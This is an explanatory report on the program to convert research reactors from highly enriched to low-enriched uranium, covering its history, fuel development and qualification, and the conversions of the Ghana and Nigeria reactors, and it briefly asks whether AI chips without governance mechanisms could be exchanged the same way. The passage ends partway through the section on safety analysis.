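# Converting research reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, and whether AI chips could be exchanged the same way

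## Research reactors, enriched uranium and the conversion program

Research reactor conversion means replacing a reactor's highly enriched uranium fuel, which is usable in nuclear weapons, with low-enriched fuel that is much harder to use that way. The reactor continues its work afterwards. The United States began a conversion program in 1978, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, runs it today. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, an undated web page, reports that more than a hundred research reactors have converted or shut down.

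### What research reactors are for

A research reactor is used to make neutrons, the uncharged particles released when uranium atoms split, while a power reactor makes heat to generate electricity. The heat from a research reactor is mostly an unwanted byproduct. In *What are Research Reactors?*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Liou and Tang count around 220 research reactors in 54 countries, more than a third of the world's operating reactors. Most have a thermal power of up to 100 megawatts, compared with 3,000 for a large power reactor, and they run cooler and need far less fuel.

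Research reactors are used most often for teaching, which is why so many are on university campuses, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a study that the US Congress ordered. Engineers also put metal samples in or beside the core to learn how years of radiation will make them swell or turn brittle, and designers of power reactors depend on those results. At some reactors, neutrons travel down tubes to instruments outside the core, where physicists use them to study the structure of materials.

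Neutrons can also turn one element into another, and two industries rely on this. Chip makers buy silicon that has been doped in a reactor, which means neutrons have changed a few of its atoms to alter its electrical properties. Hospitals need technetium-99m, the most common isotope in diagnostic scans. It forms as molybdenum-99 decays, and producers make molybdenum-99 mainly by irradiating small uranium targets in research reactors. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 66 hours and technetium-99m has a half-life of six, so nobody can stockpile either.

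The term "research reactor" covers several kinds of machine. Steady-state reactors run continuously at a set power, while pulsed reactors run in short bursts. A critical assembly is a mock-up of a reactor core that physicists use to test a layout. It sustains a chain reaction at almost no power and uses up practically no fuel. High-performance research reactors are steady-state machines with compact cores and very intense neutron output, and they have proved the hardest to convert.

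Most of this work goes better when more neutrons pass through a given spot each second. Fuel with more of the fissioning isotope in each cubic centimeter allows a smaller core and a more intense neutron field. The National Academies point out that the same property makes the fuel attractive to someone who wants a weapon.

### Enrichment and the 20% line

Uranium from a mine is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily when a slow neutron hits it. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does little to keep a chain reaction going. Enrichment is the process of raising the share of uranium-235, and the word also refers to the resulting percentage. Typical power reactor fuel is enriched to 3.5–5%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

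The IAEA, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, defines highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium enriched to 20% or more by weight. Enriched uranium below 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU). Weapon-grade uranium starts at about 90%, and research reactors have often run on 93%. Converted reactors mostly use 19.75%, which is as close to 20% as fuel makers can comfortably get.

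Recent documents also use the term high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) for LEU enriched to between 5 and 20%. In a set of NNSA slides, *NRC Commission Meeting on the Research and Test Reactors Regulatory Program*, Dix (2024) describes the whole effort as conversion from HEU to HALEU. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) uses the same wording for the FRM II reactor in Munich, whose conversion was still under way in November 2026. Only the term has changed, since 19.75% fuel is both LEU and HALEU.

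*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, by Brown and Glaser, traces the 20% limit to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The US government wanted to export research reactors with fuel "of less than weapons grade", but had never settled what that meant. Hafstad considered uranium enriched to up to 10% safe in any amount. He would allow exports of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% only if no country's total holding exceeded a fixed cap. He went as high as 20% because reactors using such fuel would need only about 20 to 25% more uranium-235 than American reactors on weapon-grade fuel, with little added cost or loss of usefulness.

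Officials dropped the cap because one reactor of a popular exported type contained most of a country's allowance, and countries with bigger plans, such as Germany and Japan, would soon have exceeded theirs. Officials later forgot the cap, but the percentage remained and became an international standard.

The 20% threshold began as a compromise, and nothing in the physics changes abruptly there, but the National Academies set out a decent technical case for it. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium, another weapons material, when it absorbs neutrons, so fuel with very low enrichment is less useful for weapons itself but produces more plutonium. A 40-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium produces about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. On weapon-grade uranium it produces less than 100 grams but uses about 30 kilograms of fresh HEU. In detailed analyses, the combined appeal of the uranium and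 plutonium for weapons is lowest at around 20% enrichment.

A state with an enrichment plant could still enrich LEU further for use in a weapon, but after conversion almost no one else could make a weapon from the reactor's fuel.

### Why fresh HEU is a theft risk

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for HEU and 75 kilograms for LEU. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum a weapon needs. They are still useful for judging scale. They also determine how often inspectors must visit, and lowering them would require more inspections than the agency can easily pay for, which makes any revision politically contentious.

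In August 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA removed 48 kilograms of fresh HEU from the Vinca Institute, a civilian site on the outskirts of Belgrade, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017). At 80% enrichment, that is about 38 kilograms of uranium-235, or one and a half significant quantities. Many sites hold much less. The US government's budget request for 2009 put the average amount of HEU needed to operate a reactor at 5 kilograms. But some critical assemblies hold hundreds or even thousands of kilograms.

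The risk of theft depends heavily on whether the fuel has been in a working reactor. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive, which makes it dangerous to carry off, and a thief would still have to separate the uranium chemically. Fresh fuel has no such radiation barrier, and fuel from a critical assembly has hardly any because these assemblies run at such low power.

Research reactors, particularly those at universities, are lightly protected by the standards of weapons facilities, according to *Reactor conversions need time not more money* in Physics Today. Many of these sites were not designed with theft in mind. In 2016 the National Academies put civilian HEU at slightly more than 60 tons worldwide and military stocks at 20 times that, but argued that the comparison is a poor measure of the danger, which depends on how vulnerable any one weapon's worth of material is. Civilian material is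 often less protected.

Apart from the risk of theft, the country that hosts a reactor may want the fuel for itself. Travelli (1995), in *The RERTR Program Status and Progress*, reported that two senior Iraqi defectors had just revealed that Saddam Hussein, shortly before invading Kuwait in 1990, ordered a nuclear weapon to be made within six months using HEU from Iraq's research reactor fuel. Travelli took this as proof that the conversion program was needed, a conclusion in which he had an obvious interest because he worked at its technical home, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. But better protection against thieves would not have helped in Iraq, where the government itself was the threat. The National Academies also prefer eliminating HEU to guarding it, arguing that security is always temporary and may fail.

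### How HEU reached civilian sites

Most of this material came from the two countries that later worked to get it back. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. According to Brown and Glaser, the policy was partly propaganda, but Washington also hoped that countries which bought American research reactors would later buy American power reactors.

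The first exported reactors used fuel enriched to 20% or less. In 1958 the United States dropped that limit and began exporting weapon-grade uranium, because operators wanted more powerful reactors and the low-enriched fuels of the 1950s could hold only a limited amount of uranium. HEU soon became the standard fuel for American-supplied reactors, and most of the existing ones switched from LEU to HEU in the first wave of conversions.

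U.S. exports of HEU grew fast, reaching almost 2.7 tons in 1967 alone. They had slowed by the early 1970s, when exports for reactors of all types averaged about 1,200 kilograms a year, according to Argonne National Laboratory's leaflet *Global Threat Reduction Initiative*. By 1978 the United States had sent almost 18 tons of HEU abroad for research reactor fuel. If nearly all of that was weapon-grade, it amounted to more than 600 significant quantities before the reactors burned any of it.

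The Soviet Union did much the same. Lebedev, in *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies*, writes that it built research reactors abroad throughout the 1960s and 1970s, chose the recipients mainly on political grounds, and supplied fuel enriched to between 36 and 90%. The National Academies give a lower maximum of 80% for Soviet exports, which is consistent with the Vinca fuel.

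A reactor near Tashkent, in what was then Soviet Uzbekistan, switched from low-enriched to highly enriched fuel and later began converting back. It opened in 1959 with a power of 2 megawatts and fuel of up to 10% enrichment. Its operators raised the power to 10 megawatts during the 1970s and ran it on fuel of up to 90% enrichment from 1979. Russian specialists reduced the enrichment to 36% in 1998, and work on reaching 19.7% began two years later. Lebedev wrote that how far this last step would go depended on money from foreign sponsors.

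### The program since 1978

India's nuclear test of 1974 changed how governments saw these exports. The Ford and Carter administrations asked scientists for a technical way to cut HEU use, and in 1978 the Department of Energy set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors (RERTR) program at Argonne. It started with foreign reactors of more than one megawatt that ran on American HEU, because each core held several kilograms of it and needed regular refueling. The program expanded to American reactors in the 1980s.

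The Soviet Union began its own, quieter program at about the same time. It developed fuel enriched to 36% for the reactors it had supplied, but work on fuel below 20% stopped in 1988, as Travelli (1994) reported in *Using Low-Enriched Uranium in Research Reactors* after visiting Moscow. American and Russian institutes agreed to cooperate in 1993. Budget cuts had halted American development of new fuels at the end of 1989, and it did not resume until the mid-1990s.

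After the attacks of September 11, 2001, concern shifted from states toward terrorists. In 2004 NNSA created the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI), which combined conversion with the removal and protection of nuclear material. It had more money and covered more reactors, including ones that neither the United States nor Russia had designed. A reorganization in January 2015 moved the work to NNSA's Office of Material Management and Minimization, where the Office of Conversion now handles it.

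The program's bargain with operators has stayed much the same under all three of its names. An operator gives up HEU and commits to running on LEU. In return, the program develops a substitute fuel, helps work out whether the reactor can use it safely, and promises to avoid significant penalties in experiments, costs or safety. For many years the United States also took back spent fuel of American origin, but only from operators who had committed to convert. This was a real help to those with nowhere to put the fuel. The program had to offer operators a way to keep working because it sought their cooperation rather than closing their reactors, which would have removed the HEU just as well.

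### The question for AI chips

An AI chip is a processor designed for the many simultaneous calculations that training and running AI models require. Data centers hold thousands of them. A governance mechanism is a feature in or attached to an AI chip that lets someone verify the chip's location or activity, or that limits its use. Chips with such a mechanism are governed, and those without one are ungoverned. Rules for new chips would not change the ungoverned chips already in data centers, much as a ban on new HEU-fueled reactors would have left existing reactors running on HEU. The chips' owners bought them to do useful work and will not want to lose it. Could those owners be persuaded to exchange ungoverned chips for governed ones, as reactor operators exchanged HEU fuel for low-enriched fuel, and what would someone have to offer them?

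## How low-enriched fuel can replace highly enriched fuel

A reactor core needs a minimum amount of uranium-235 to start a chain reaction, and more to keep it going until the next refueling. A gram of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains about a fifth as much uranium-235 as a gram of weapon-grade uranium. A converted reactor therefore needs about five times as much uranium, or more, and it usually has to fit in the same space as the old fuel.

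Most of these reactors use fuel in thin plates. Each plate has a middle layer of uranium-bearing material, which engineers call the meat, sealed in aluminum cladding. Water flows through narrow channels between the plates and carries away the heat. According to the National Academies, designers try not to change this geometry because safety analyses rest on long experience with how water cools plates of a particular shape, and because the beam tubes and experiments are positioned around a core of a particular size. The extra uranium therefore has to go into the meat, mostly by raising its uranium density, which is the grams of uranium, of all isotopes, in each cubic centimeter of meat.

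### The density calculation

To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the same volume, the uranium density has to rise by a factor of about 4.7, the ratio of the two enrichments (93% / 19.75%).

In practice that is not quite enough. LEU contains far more uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons, so the core needs some additional uranium-235 to compensate. Other elements in the fuel may absorb neutrons as well. Some operators also plan to raise the reactor's power after conversion to make up for lost performance, and a higher power uses up fuel faster. The National Academies put the combined allowance at a factor of between 1.2 and 2.0, depending on the reactor. Each kilogram of HEU then gives way to between 5.6 and 9.4 kilograms of LEU. In short:

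LEU density needed = HEU density × 4.7 × allowance

Based on the enrichment ratio alone, replacing an HEU fuel that has 0.9 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter (g/cm³) requires an LEU fuel with 4.2 g/cm³. Uranium silicide, the densest LEU fuel in wide use, reaches 4.8 g/cm³, which leaves an allowance of about 13%. That is slightly below the National Academies' range, but the range also covers power increases, which the early conversions did not involve, and neutron absorption by molybdenum, which silicide does not contain. If the fuel still holds too little uranium, a designer may be able to make the meat slightly thicker.

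If the HEU fuel has a uranium density of 3 g/cm³, the ratio alone means its LEU replacement needs 14.1 g/cm³, and an allowance of only 10% raises that to 15.5. Pure uranium metal has a density of about 19 g/cm³, so there is hardly room in the meat for anything else. Germany's FRM II has a problem of this kind because it already runs on a high-density silicide fuel made with HEU. Holmström (2025), in *Qualification of advanced LEU fuels for high-power research reactor conversion designs*, identifies a solid alloy of uranium and molybdenum as the only fuel system with enough uranium for this reactor. The American conversion program had developed silicide to help reactors stop using HEU, but FRM II's designers combined it with HEU, and no LEU fuel then qualified could match the resulting core.

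The allowance can be large. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's reactor, each fuel element, a bundle of 15 plates, holds 545 grams of uranium, of which 508 are uranium-235. In *U.S. High Performance Research Reactor Conversion Program*, Wilson, Bergeron and colleagues describe an LEU design with 4,900 grams of uranium per element, including 968 grams of uranium-235. Total uranium rises ninefold, which is the enrichment ratio of 4.7 multiplied by an allowance of 1.9. Part of the increase supports a planned rise in power from 6 to 7 megawatts. The new element has 19 plates, and the meat in each is thinner because the solid alloy is so dense.

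Extra uranium-235 keeps the reactor running but does not fully restore the supply of neutrons to experiments. Wilson and colleagues estimate that American high-performance reactors typically lose about 15% of their neutron flux before designers compensate.

### From aluminide to silicide

Most research reactor fuel is dispersion fuel. Manufacturers mix particles of a uranium compound into aluminum and roll the mixture, called the meat, between aluminum plates until everything bonds. The meat's uranium density is the compound's uranium density multiplied by the fraction of the meat's volume that the particles fill. That fraction cannot go much above 50 to 55%. Beyond this, plates are harder to make and manufacturers have to discard more of them. The aluminum also no longer determines how the plate conducts heat and holds together, which raises the risk of failure in the reactor.

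A fuel developer can therefore pack in more particles, up to the limit, or find a compound with more uranium in it. The conversion program began by packing in more particles. In 1978, reactors mainly used three HEU fuels: uranium aluminide, uranium oxide and uranium-zirconium hydride. The hydride is an alloy rather than a dispersion, and it fuels the TRIGA reactors built by the American company General Atomics. With HEU, none of the three needed much uranium in the meat, so there was room for more. *The RERTR Program* (Travelli, 1998) gives the densities before and after this work. The table combines them with figures for the newer fuels from the National Academies, Holmström, and Wilson and colleagues.

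| Fuel | Highest density with HEU in 1978 (g/cm³) | Density with LEU (g/cm³) | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide in aluminum | 1.7 | 2.3 | Qualified |
| Uranium oxide in aluminum | 1.3 | 3.2 | Qualified |
| Uranium-zirconium hydride | 0.5 | 3.7 | Qualified |
| Uranium silicide in aluminum | not in use | 4.8 | Qualified, with US approval in 1988 |
| High-density uranium silicide | not in use | 5.3 | Belgian operator has asked to use it |
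| Uranium-molybdenum particles in aluminum | not in use | 8.0–8.5 | Not qualified |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum foil | not in use | 15.3–15.5 | Not qualified |

The uranium densities of aluminide and oxide fuels were still too low for many reactors after the improvement. By the formula above, aluminide at 2.3 g/cm³ can replace only HEU fuels of about 0.4 g/cm³ or less, and oxide can replace only those below about 0.6 g/cm³.

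Silicide (U₃Si₂) was the program's big success. Engineers tested a whole core of it in the Oak Ridge Research Reactor in Tennessee, gradually adding the new elements alongside the old ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the fuel in 1988 for densities of up to 4.8 g/cm³. By October 1997, four manufacturers in four countries were routinely making it for nineteen reactors, according to Travelli. Large test reactors in Japan, France, the Netherlands, South Africa and Poland adopted it between 1994 and 2012. The National Academies' *Progress, Challenges, and Opportunities for Converting U.S. and Russian Research Reactors* (2012) judged the qualified LEU fuels, which included silicide and the older fuels, adequate for all but the high-performance reactors.

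At the end of the 1990s, engineers estimated that most of the remaining reactors would need uranium densities between 6.5 and 8.5 g/cm³. Later calculations raised the minimum to about 9 g/cm³ for most of the American reactors. Silicide could not reach these densities because even at 6.5 g/cm³ its particles would fill 60% of the meat, which is over the manufacturing limit. A related compound, U₃Si, contains more uranium, and small test plates made with it reached 6.1 g/cm³. But U₃Si became amorphous under irradiation, meaning its atoms lost their regular crystal arrangement, and the program concluded that plates containing it would be unsafe beyond limited use.

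### How a new fuel qualifies

Fuel qualification is the series of irradiation tests and regulatory reviews that show a new fuel is safe to use. The main worry is that the fuel will swell, because when a uranium atom splits, the fragments take up more room than the original atom, and some of them are gases. A fuel plate that swells too much narrows the water channel beside it and gets hotter. It may then break and release radioactive material into the cooling water.

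Before testing begins, engineers calculate the harshest conditions the fuel will meet in each reactor, including the highest power density and fission density. Power density is the rate at which a cubic centimeter of fuel gives off heat. Fission density is the number of atoms that have split in that cubic centimeter over the fuel's life. It rises with burnup, the percentage of the original uranium-235 used up. The fuel has to keep its shape and contain its fission products across the full range of power and fission densities, with a margin for safety.

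The National Academies divide a single experiment into six steps:

1. Partners agree on what to test and under what conditions, which takes three to six months, or as long as two years if nobody has set aside a budget.
2. Engineers calculate how the samples will behave and submit the analysis to the test reactor's safety authority. A manufacturer makes the samples, which takes six to twelve months.
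3. The samples go into a reactor for six to twelve months, and often longer.
4. They then sit for six to nine months while the most intense radioactivity dies away.
5. Technicians examine them by remote control behind heavy shielding. They measure thickness and burnup first, then cut the plates open to look at the fuel under microscopes. Initial results take six to nine months, but some of the finer work comes one or two years later.
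6. Analysts spend another three to six months working out what the results mean.

Some of these steps can overlap, so one experiment usually takes two to four years. More money would not speed up the irradiation or the cooling very much, because physical processes determine how long they take. Reactor space is also limited. Many tests take place in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and the BR2 reactor in Belgium, both of which still need a new fuel before they can convert.

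Qualification takes a series of such experiments, which become increasingly demanding. In the usual progression, as Holmström describes it, testing starts with miniature plates, because a failure there releases little radioactive material, and moves on to full-size flat plates under moderate conditions. Later tests raise the heat flowing through each square centimeter of plate from 250–350 watts to more than 500, and the burnup from 40–50% to more than 70%. Curved plates and complete assemblies follow. In the last stage, a reactor runs its first complete element of the new fuel, called a lead test assembly, before ordering a full supply. Manufacturing has to develop in parallel, from laboratory samples to a production line, because plates from a different process may behave differently. Regulators then need about one to three years for their own review.

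### Why uranium-molybdenum dispersion fuel failed

When the American program resumed fuel development in 1996, it looked for a material much denser than silicide. Uranium metal was the obvious candidate, but only its gamma crystal phase is stable under irradiation. Adding molybdenum keeps the metal in that phase. Molybdenum also captures ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminum does, so developers settled on about 7% by weight for dispersion fuel. The alloy has a uranium density of about 16 g/cm³, which gives the meat a density of about 8 g/cm³ of uranium when alloy particles fill half its volume.

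In early tests in Idaho, Argonne's very small plates performed very well, some to 70% burnup. In *Status and Progress of the RERTR Program in the Year 2000*, Travelli (2000) expected to qualify fuel of 8–9 g/cm³ by the end of 2005. The alloy also seemed likely to solve a disposal problem, because the French company that reprocessed spent research reactor fuel would not accept silicide but had indicated that it would take uranium-molybdenum.

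France's atomic energy commission then ran the first tests on full-size plates, using particles with 7% molybdenum in plain aluminum at 8.0 to 8.5 g/cm³. The plates in the IRIS-1 test, at the OSIRIS reactor near Paris, thickened by only about 70 micrometers. Two further tests, IRIS-2 at OSIRIS and FUTURE at BR2, used higher power densities. In both, plates swelled sharply in one place, a failure engineers call pillowing, at less than 2.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimeter. The IRIS-1 plates had survived 4.5 × 10²¹.

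The plates differed in their fuel powder as well as their power density. IRIS-1 used ground powder, whose jagged particles made the fuel meat more resistant to pillowing, while the plates that failed contained smooth spheres produced by atomization. Switching to ground powder was not a practical solution because uranium-molybdenum is too ductile to grind on an industrial scale.

After the failures of 2003, researchers re-examined some of Argonne's earlier miniature plates and found the same process at an early stage. The plates had been too small to pillow. Testing begins with miniature plates because they are safe and cheap, but this result showed that they can miss a problem that appears in larger plates.

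The cause was a chemical reaction between the particles and the surrounding aluminum, which forms a layer on each particle that grows during irradiation. *Transmission electron microscopy investigation of irradiated U–7 wt% Mo dispersion fuel*, which examined material from the FUTURE plates, confirmed that this layer becomes completely amorphous. An amorphous layer cannot hold fission gas in small, stable bubbles, so the gas collects in voids between the layer and the aluminum, and the plate swells until it fails. *Irradiation behavior of the interaction product of U-Mo fuel particle dispersion*, by Argonne researchers, describes a similar process in which the layer behaves rather like a fluid and gas-filled pores in it grow and merge.

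### The remedies and where they stand

Developers tried two main ways of controlling the reaction. Adding silicon to the aluminum slows it down, and coating the particles with silicon or zirconium nitride is meant to keep the two metals apart. Both helped a good deal. Plates with 2% silicon stayed stable in the IRIS-3 test, and plates with more silicon, or with coatings, reached about 60% burnup, or 4.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimeter, in later tests at BR2.

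Other variants gave more mixed results. Ripert and Lemoine reported on a French test of particles with an oxide layer, in aluminum with added silicon. The plates did not pillow, but three of the four thickened to the reactor's permitted limit, and the operators had to stop irradiating them. *Irradiation behavior of ground U(Mo) fuel with and without Si added* describes a plate made with ground powder that grew 66% thicker but stayed intact. Even an intact plate is unacceptable if it takes up the space that the cooling water needs.

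A second problem appeared at higher burnup, when swelling in the improved plates suddenly sped up between 4.7 and 5.0 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimeter. The fuel had to reach 6.8 × 10²¹ to cover all four of Europe's high-performance reactors. The interaction layer could not be the cause this time, because plates with coated particles swelled the same way despite having very little of it. The leading explanation in 2016 was that the alloy recrystallizes into finer grains, which makes the particles swell. Developers proposed heating the powder beforehand to give it larger, more uniform grains.

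The National Academies thought the tests already covered the High Flux Reactor at Grenoble in France, where conditions are less demanding on the fuel. The other European reactors needed more evidence, which has been slow to arrive. HERACLES, a consortium of European reactor operators and fuel developers, chose a version with round, heat-treated particles, coated with about one micrometer of zirconium nitride and surrounded by plain aluminum. It planned to start irradiating full-size plates in mid-2025, but the plates were still unfinished at the end of September, according to CORDIS's *EUropean QUalification Approach for Low EnrIched Fuel sYstems for secure production supply*, a progress report on the European Union's fuel project. The powder had been heat-treated but not yet coated.

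Holmström writes that uranium-molybdenum dispersion fuel is no longer a primary choice for converting Europe's high-performance reactors, which had been its main market, although HERACLES intends to finish the tests in case operators of other reactors want it. The remedies for the original failure seem to work, but it is not yet clear whether heat treatment also prevents the later swelling in full-size plates. The fuel is still unqualified more than twenty years after the first plates failed.

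### The return to silicide

In 2015 European developers reconsidered silicide. Operators care about the amount of uranium behind each square centimeter of plate, which is the density multiplied by the thickness of the meat. Modestly raising the density, thickening the meat, or both could therefore make this familiar fuel work in some of the reactors whose operators had been waiting for uranium-molybdenum. The modified fuel would still need new tests, since even the ordinary 4.8 g/cm³ version was qualified only for low- and medium-power reactors.

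*Swelling behavior of high density U3Si2 dispersion fuel* describes a first step, irradiating four plates at BR2 under representative conditions. South Korean researchers went further with a similar fuel, irradiating it at up to 470 watts per square centimeter and to a peak burnup of 74%. They saw nothing abnormal on visual inspection, according to World Nuclear News' *KAERI completes irradiation tests for high-density research reactor fuel*.

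The French manufacturer Framatome delivered three lead test assemblies to BR2 in April 2025, with a fuel density of 5.3 g/cm³ (Nuclear Engineering International). The assemblies went through a normal series of operating cycles without any reported defect, and BR2's operator signed a supply contract (World Nuclear News, *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor*). The operator has asked the Belgian regulator for permission to run on LEU (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel*, 2026). If the regulator agrees, BR2, one of the world's most powerful research reactors, will convert with a fuel only about 10% denser than the one American regulators approved in 1988.

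### Why solid foil is hard to make

At 5.3 g/cm³, silicide is still far below the density FRM II needs. Developers can instead leave out the aluminum matrix and use a solid foil of uranium with 10% molybdenum, which they call monolithic fuel. Aluminum no longer surrounds individual fuel particles, so the area where it can react with the fuel is much smaller. The United States chose foil for all its high-performance reactors because some needed the density and a single fuel would spread the cost of a production line. By 2025, the choice applied to all of them except the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, according to Holmström.

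In the first miniature plates of foil fuel, the aluminum cladding often peeled away from the uranium. Putting a layer of zirconium about 25 micrometers thick between them stopped this. The National Academies expected foil with this layer to qualify for up to 8 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimeter, roughly the most that LEU can reach.

The remaining difficulty is largely in manufacturing. A fuel maker casts and machines an ingot of the alloy, covers both sides with zirconium, and welds it inside a steel case to keep out oxygen. Hot rolling bonds the zirconium to the alloy and thins the ingot into foil. Workers then take the foil out of the case, roll it cold to its final thickness, cut it to size and enclose it in aluminum. They seal a stack of these plates in a steel container and press it from all sides at high temperature until the layers bond. They then open the container and machine each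 plate to its finished dimensions. Factories make dispersion fuel in a largely different way, so the manufacturers' decades of experience with it are of limited help.

Adjusting the amount of uranium is also harder. Designers often want less uranium where the fuel would otherwise run too hot. In dispersion fuel they can use fewer particles there, but the alloy fixes a foil's density, so they have to vary the foil's thickness instead. The Oak Ridge reactor was the hardest case because its fuel layer changes in thickness across the width of each curved plate and some plates include a neutron absorber. Developers had to consider using specially shaped rollers. Other operators simplified their designs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave up the fine cooling fins on its plates, and engineers found a way to remove the absorber from the Advanced Test Reactor's fuel plates.

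The finished plate contains metals that expand and stiffen differently, and manufacturing leaves them under stress. Baird, Zirker and colleagues expect operation to relieve these stresses early on and new ones to build up when the reactor shuts down.

Nobody knew in 2016 what foil would cost at full production. In 2014 the American manufacturer BWXT had estimated that fabricating it would cost slightly less than fabricating HEU fuel for two reactors, 20 to 28% more for two others and 81% more for Oak Ridge. But those estimates left out the cost of the cast alloy and assumed that 88% of foils and 90% of plates would pass inspection, rates nobody had yet achieved with foil.

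Since then, production has moved beyond the laboratory. Hanson, Marshall and colleagues describe the first irradiation of miniature foil plates made by a commercial manufacturer. NNSA says the American fuel is in the final stage of demonstration tests before an application for regulatory approval. CORDIS reports that Europe's first foil plates have completed irradiation at BR2. By November 2026, Framatome had made trial plates in the final dimensions for FRM II, though with depleted uranium.

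## The steps of converting one reactor

Even when a qualified fuel is available, each reactor needs its own core design, safety analysis and permission from the national regulator. Someone then has to make the fuel, exchange it for the old core and remove the HEU. For the Georgia Tech reactor, Argonne's engineers wanted a design that would keep or improve performance and safety margins, leave the operating rules much as they were, and use a proven fuel assembly that was economical to make (Matos, Mo and Woodruff, 1992, *Analyses for Conversion of the Georgia Tech Research Reactor*).

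Two small reactors in Ghana and Nigeria went through the whole sequence between 2006 and 2018. Both are miniature neutron source reactors, a type that the China Institute of Atomic Energy has built since the mid-1980s and exported to five countries. Each core is 23 centimeters wide and 23 centimeters high, and originally held about a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%. Researchers use these reactors for teaching and for neutron activation analysis, in which they irradiate a sample of rock or tissue and identify its elements from the gamma rays it gives off. One core lasts decades, so converting the reactor means replacing all its fuel at once.

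*Completion of Ghana's MNSR Conversion from HEU to LEU* (Odoi, Aboh and colleagues, 2017) gives the dates for Ghana, and *Nigerian Nuclear Regulatory Authority Experience on NIRR-1 Core Conversion* (Omeje) gives most of those for Nigeria.

| Step | Who did the work | Ghana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study and core design | Argonne and the operators, in an IAEA project | 2006–2012 | 2006–2012 |
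| Agreement to supply the fuel | IAEA, China and the host government | February 2014 | Requested January 2016 |
| Trial of the new core in China | China Institute of Atomic Energy | July–August 2016 | Before delivery in October 2018 |
| Removal of the HEU core | Local staff with Russian equipment | August 28, 2016 | October 23, 2018 |
| First chain reaction with LEU | Chinese and local teams | July 13, 2017 | Test began October 31, 2018 |
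| Full power | Chinese and local teams | August 2017 | Early December 2018 |
| Return of the HEU to China | Russian company arranged the transport | August 27–29, 2017 | Arrived December 6, 2018 |

### Feasibility study and core design

From December 2006 to March 2012, the IAEA ran a joint study with the countries that owned these reactors. Argonne built a computer model of a typical core, first with HEU and then with LEU, and engineers in each country adapted it to their own reactor. The IAEA's *Analyses Supporting Conversion of Research Reactors from High Enriched Uranium Fuel* collects the results.

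Uranium density, the main obstacle for many other reactors, was not a problem here. The old fuel was an alloy of uranium and aluminum with less than 28% uranium by weight. The designers replaced it with uranium dioxide, which is 88% uranium. At 19.75% enrichment, a core with the usual number of fuel pins would have held too much uranium-235. These reactors must stay within 4 mk of excess reactivity, which means that each generation of neutrons can be at most about 0.4% larger than the one before when the control rod is fully out.

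The designers could either use fewer pins or lower the enrichment. The chain reaction slows as the water heats up, which is a natural safety feature of the reactor. Using fewer pins would weaken this effect by leaving more water around each gram of uranium-235. In Argonne's calculations, heating the core from 20 to 100°C lowers its reactivity by 19.7 mk with HEU fuel, 12.8 mk with 206 pins at 19.75% enrichment, and 19.0 mk with the usual 347 pins at 12.5% enrichment. The designers therefore chose the lower enrichment. The fuel ended up at 13%, and Odoi, Gbadago and colleagues (2017), in *Conversion of the Ghana's Miniature Neutron Source Reactor from HEU to LEU*, explain that this small increase ensured the core would not need more than the 350 pins it has room for.

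At equal power, the LEU core supplies 7 to 10% fewer slow neutrons to the tubes that hold the samples. The designers made up for the loss by raising the reactor's power from 30 to 34 kilowatts. Even at the higher power, the calculated life of the core rises from 810 full-power days to 903. In a reactor that runs two hours a day, four days a week and 48 weeks a year, the core would last 56 years instead of 51.

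### Safety analysis and permission

The safety analysis has to show that the new core is safe in normal operation, in accidents and during the exchange. One of the limits is the power at which water starts to boil at the hottest pin. Argonne calculated this as 51 kilowatts for the HEU core and 53 for the LEU core, allowing for manufacturing tolerances and other uncertainties and using the more cautious of two heat-transfer formulas. But the LEU core runs at a higher power, so the gap between normal operating power and the boiling limit narrows from 21 kilowatts to 19.

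The new core also needed a control rod with a thicker cadmium absorber, 4.5 millimeters across instead of 3.9. *Practical Application of LEU Fuel for NIRR-1 Safe Operation* (Adedoyin, 2022) says the Nigerian core has a better shutdown margin, which is how far the chain reaction falls below the self-sustaining level when the rod is fully in. But Argonne's calculations for a typical core give a slightly smaller margin with LEU and the thicker rod, 2.7 mk compared with almost 3 mk for the HEU core. The actual Nigerian core may differ from the model.

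Exchanging the cores is risky because the control rod has to come out first. Workers therefore begin by putting cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the sample tubes. Following the procedure keeps the core at least 6.8 mk below the level at which a chain reaction sustains itself. If workers forgot the cadmium and continued, the core would rise to 5.6 mk above that level.

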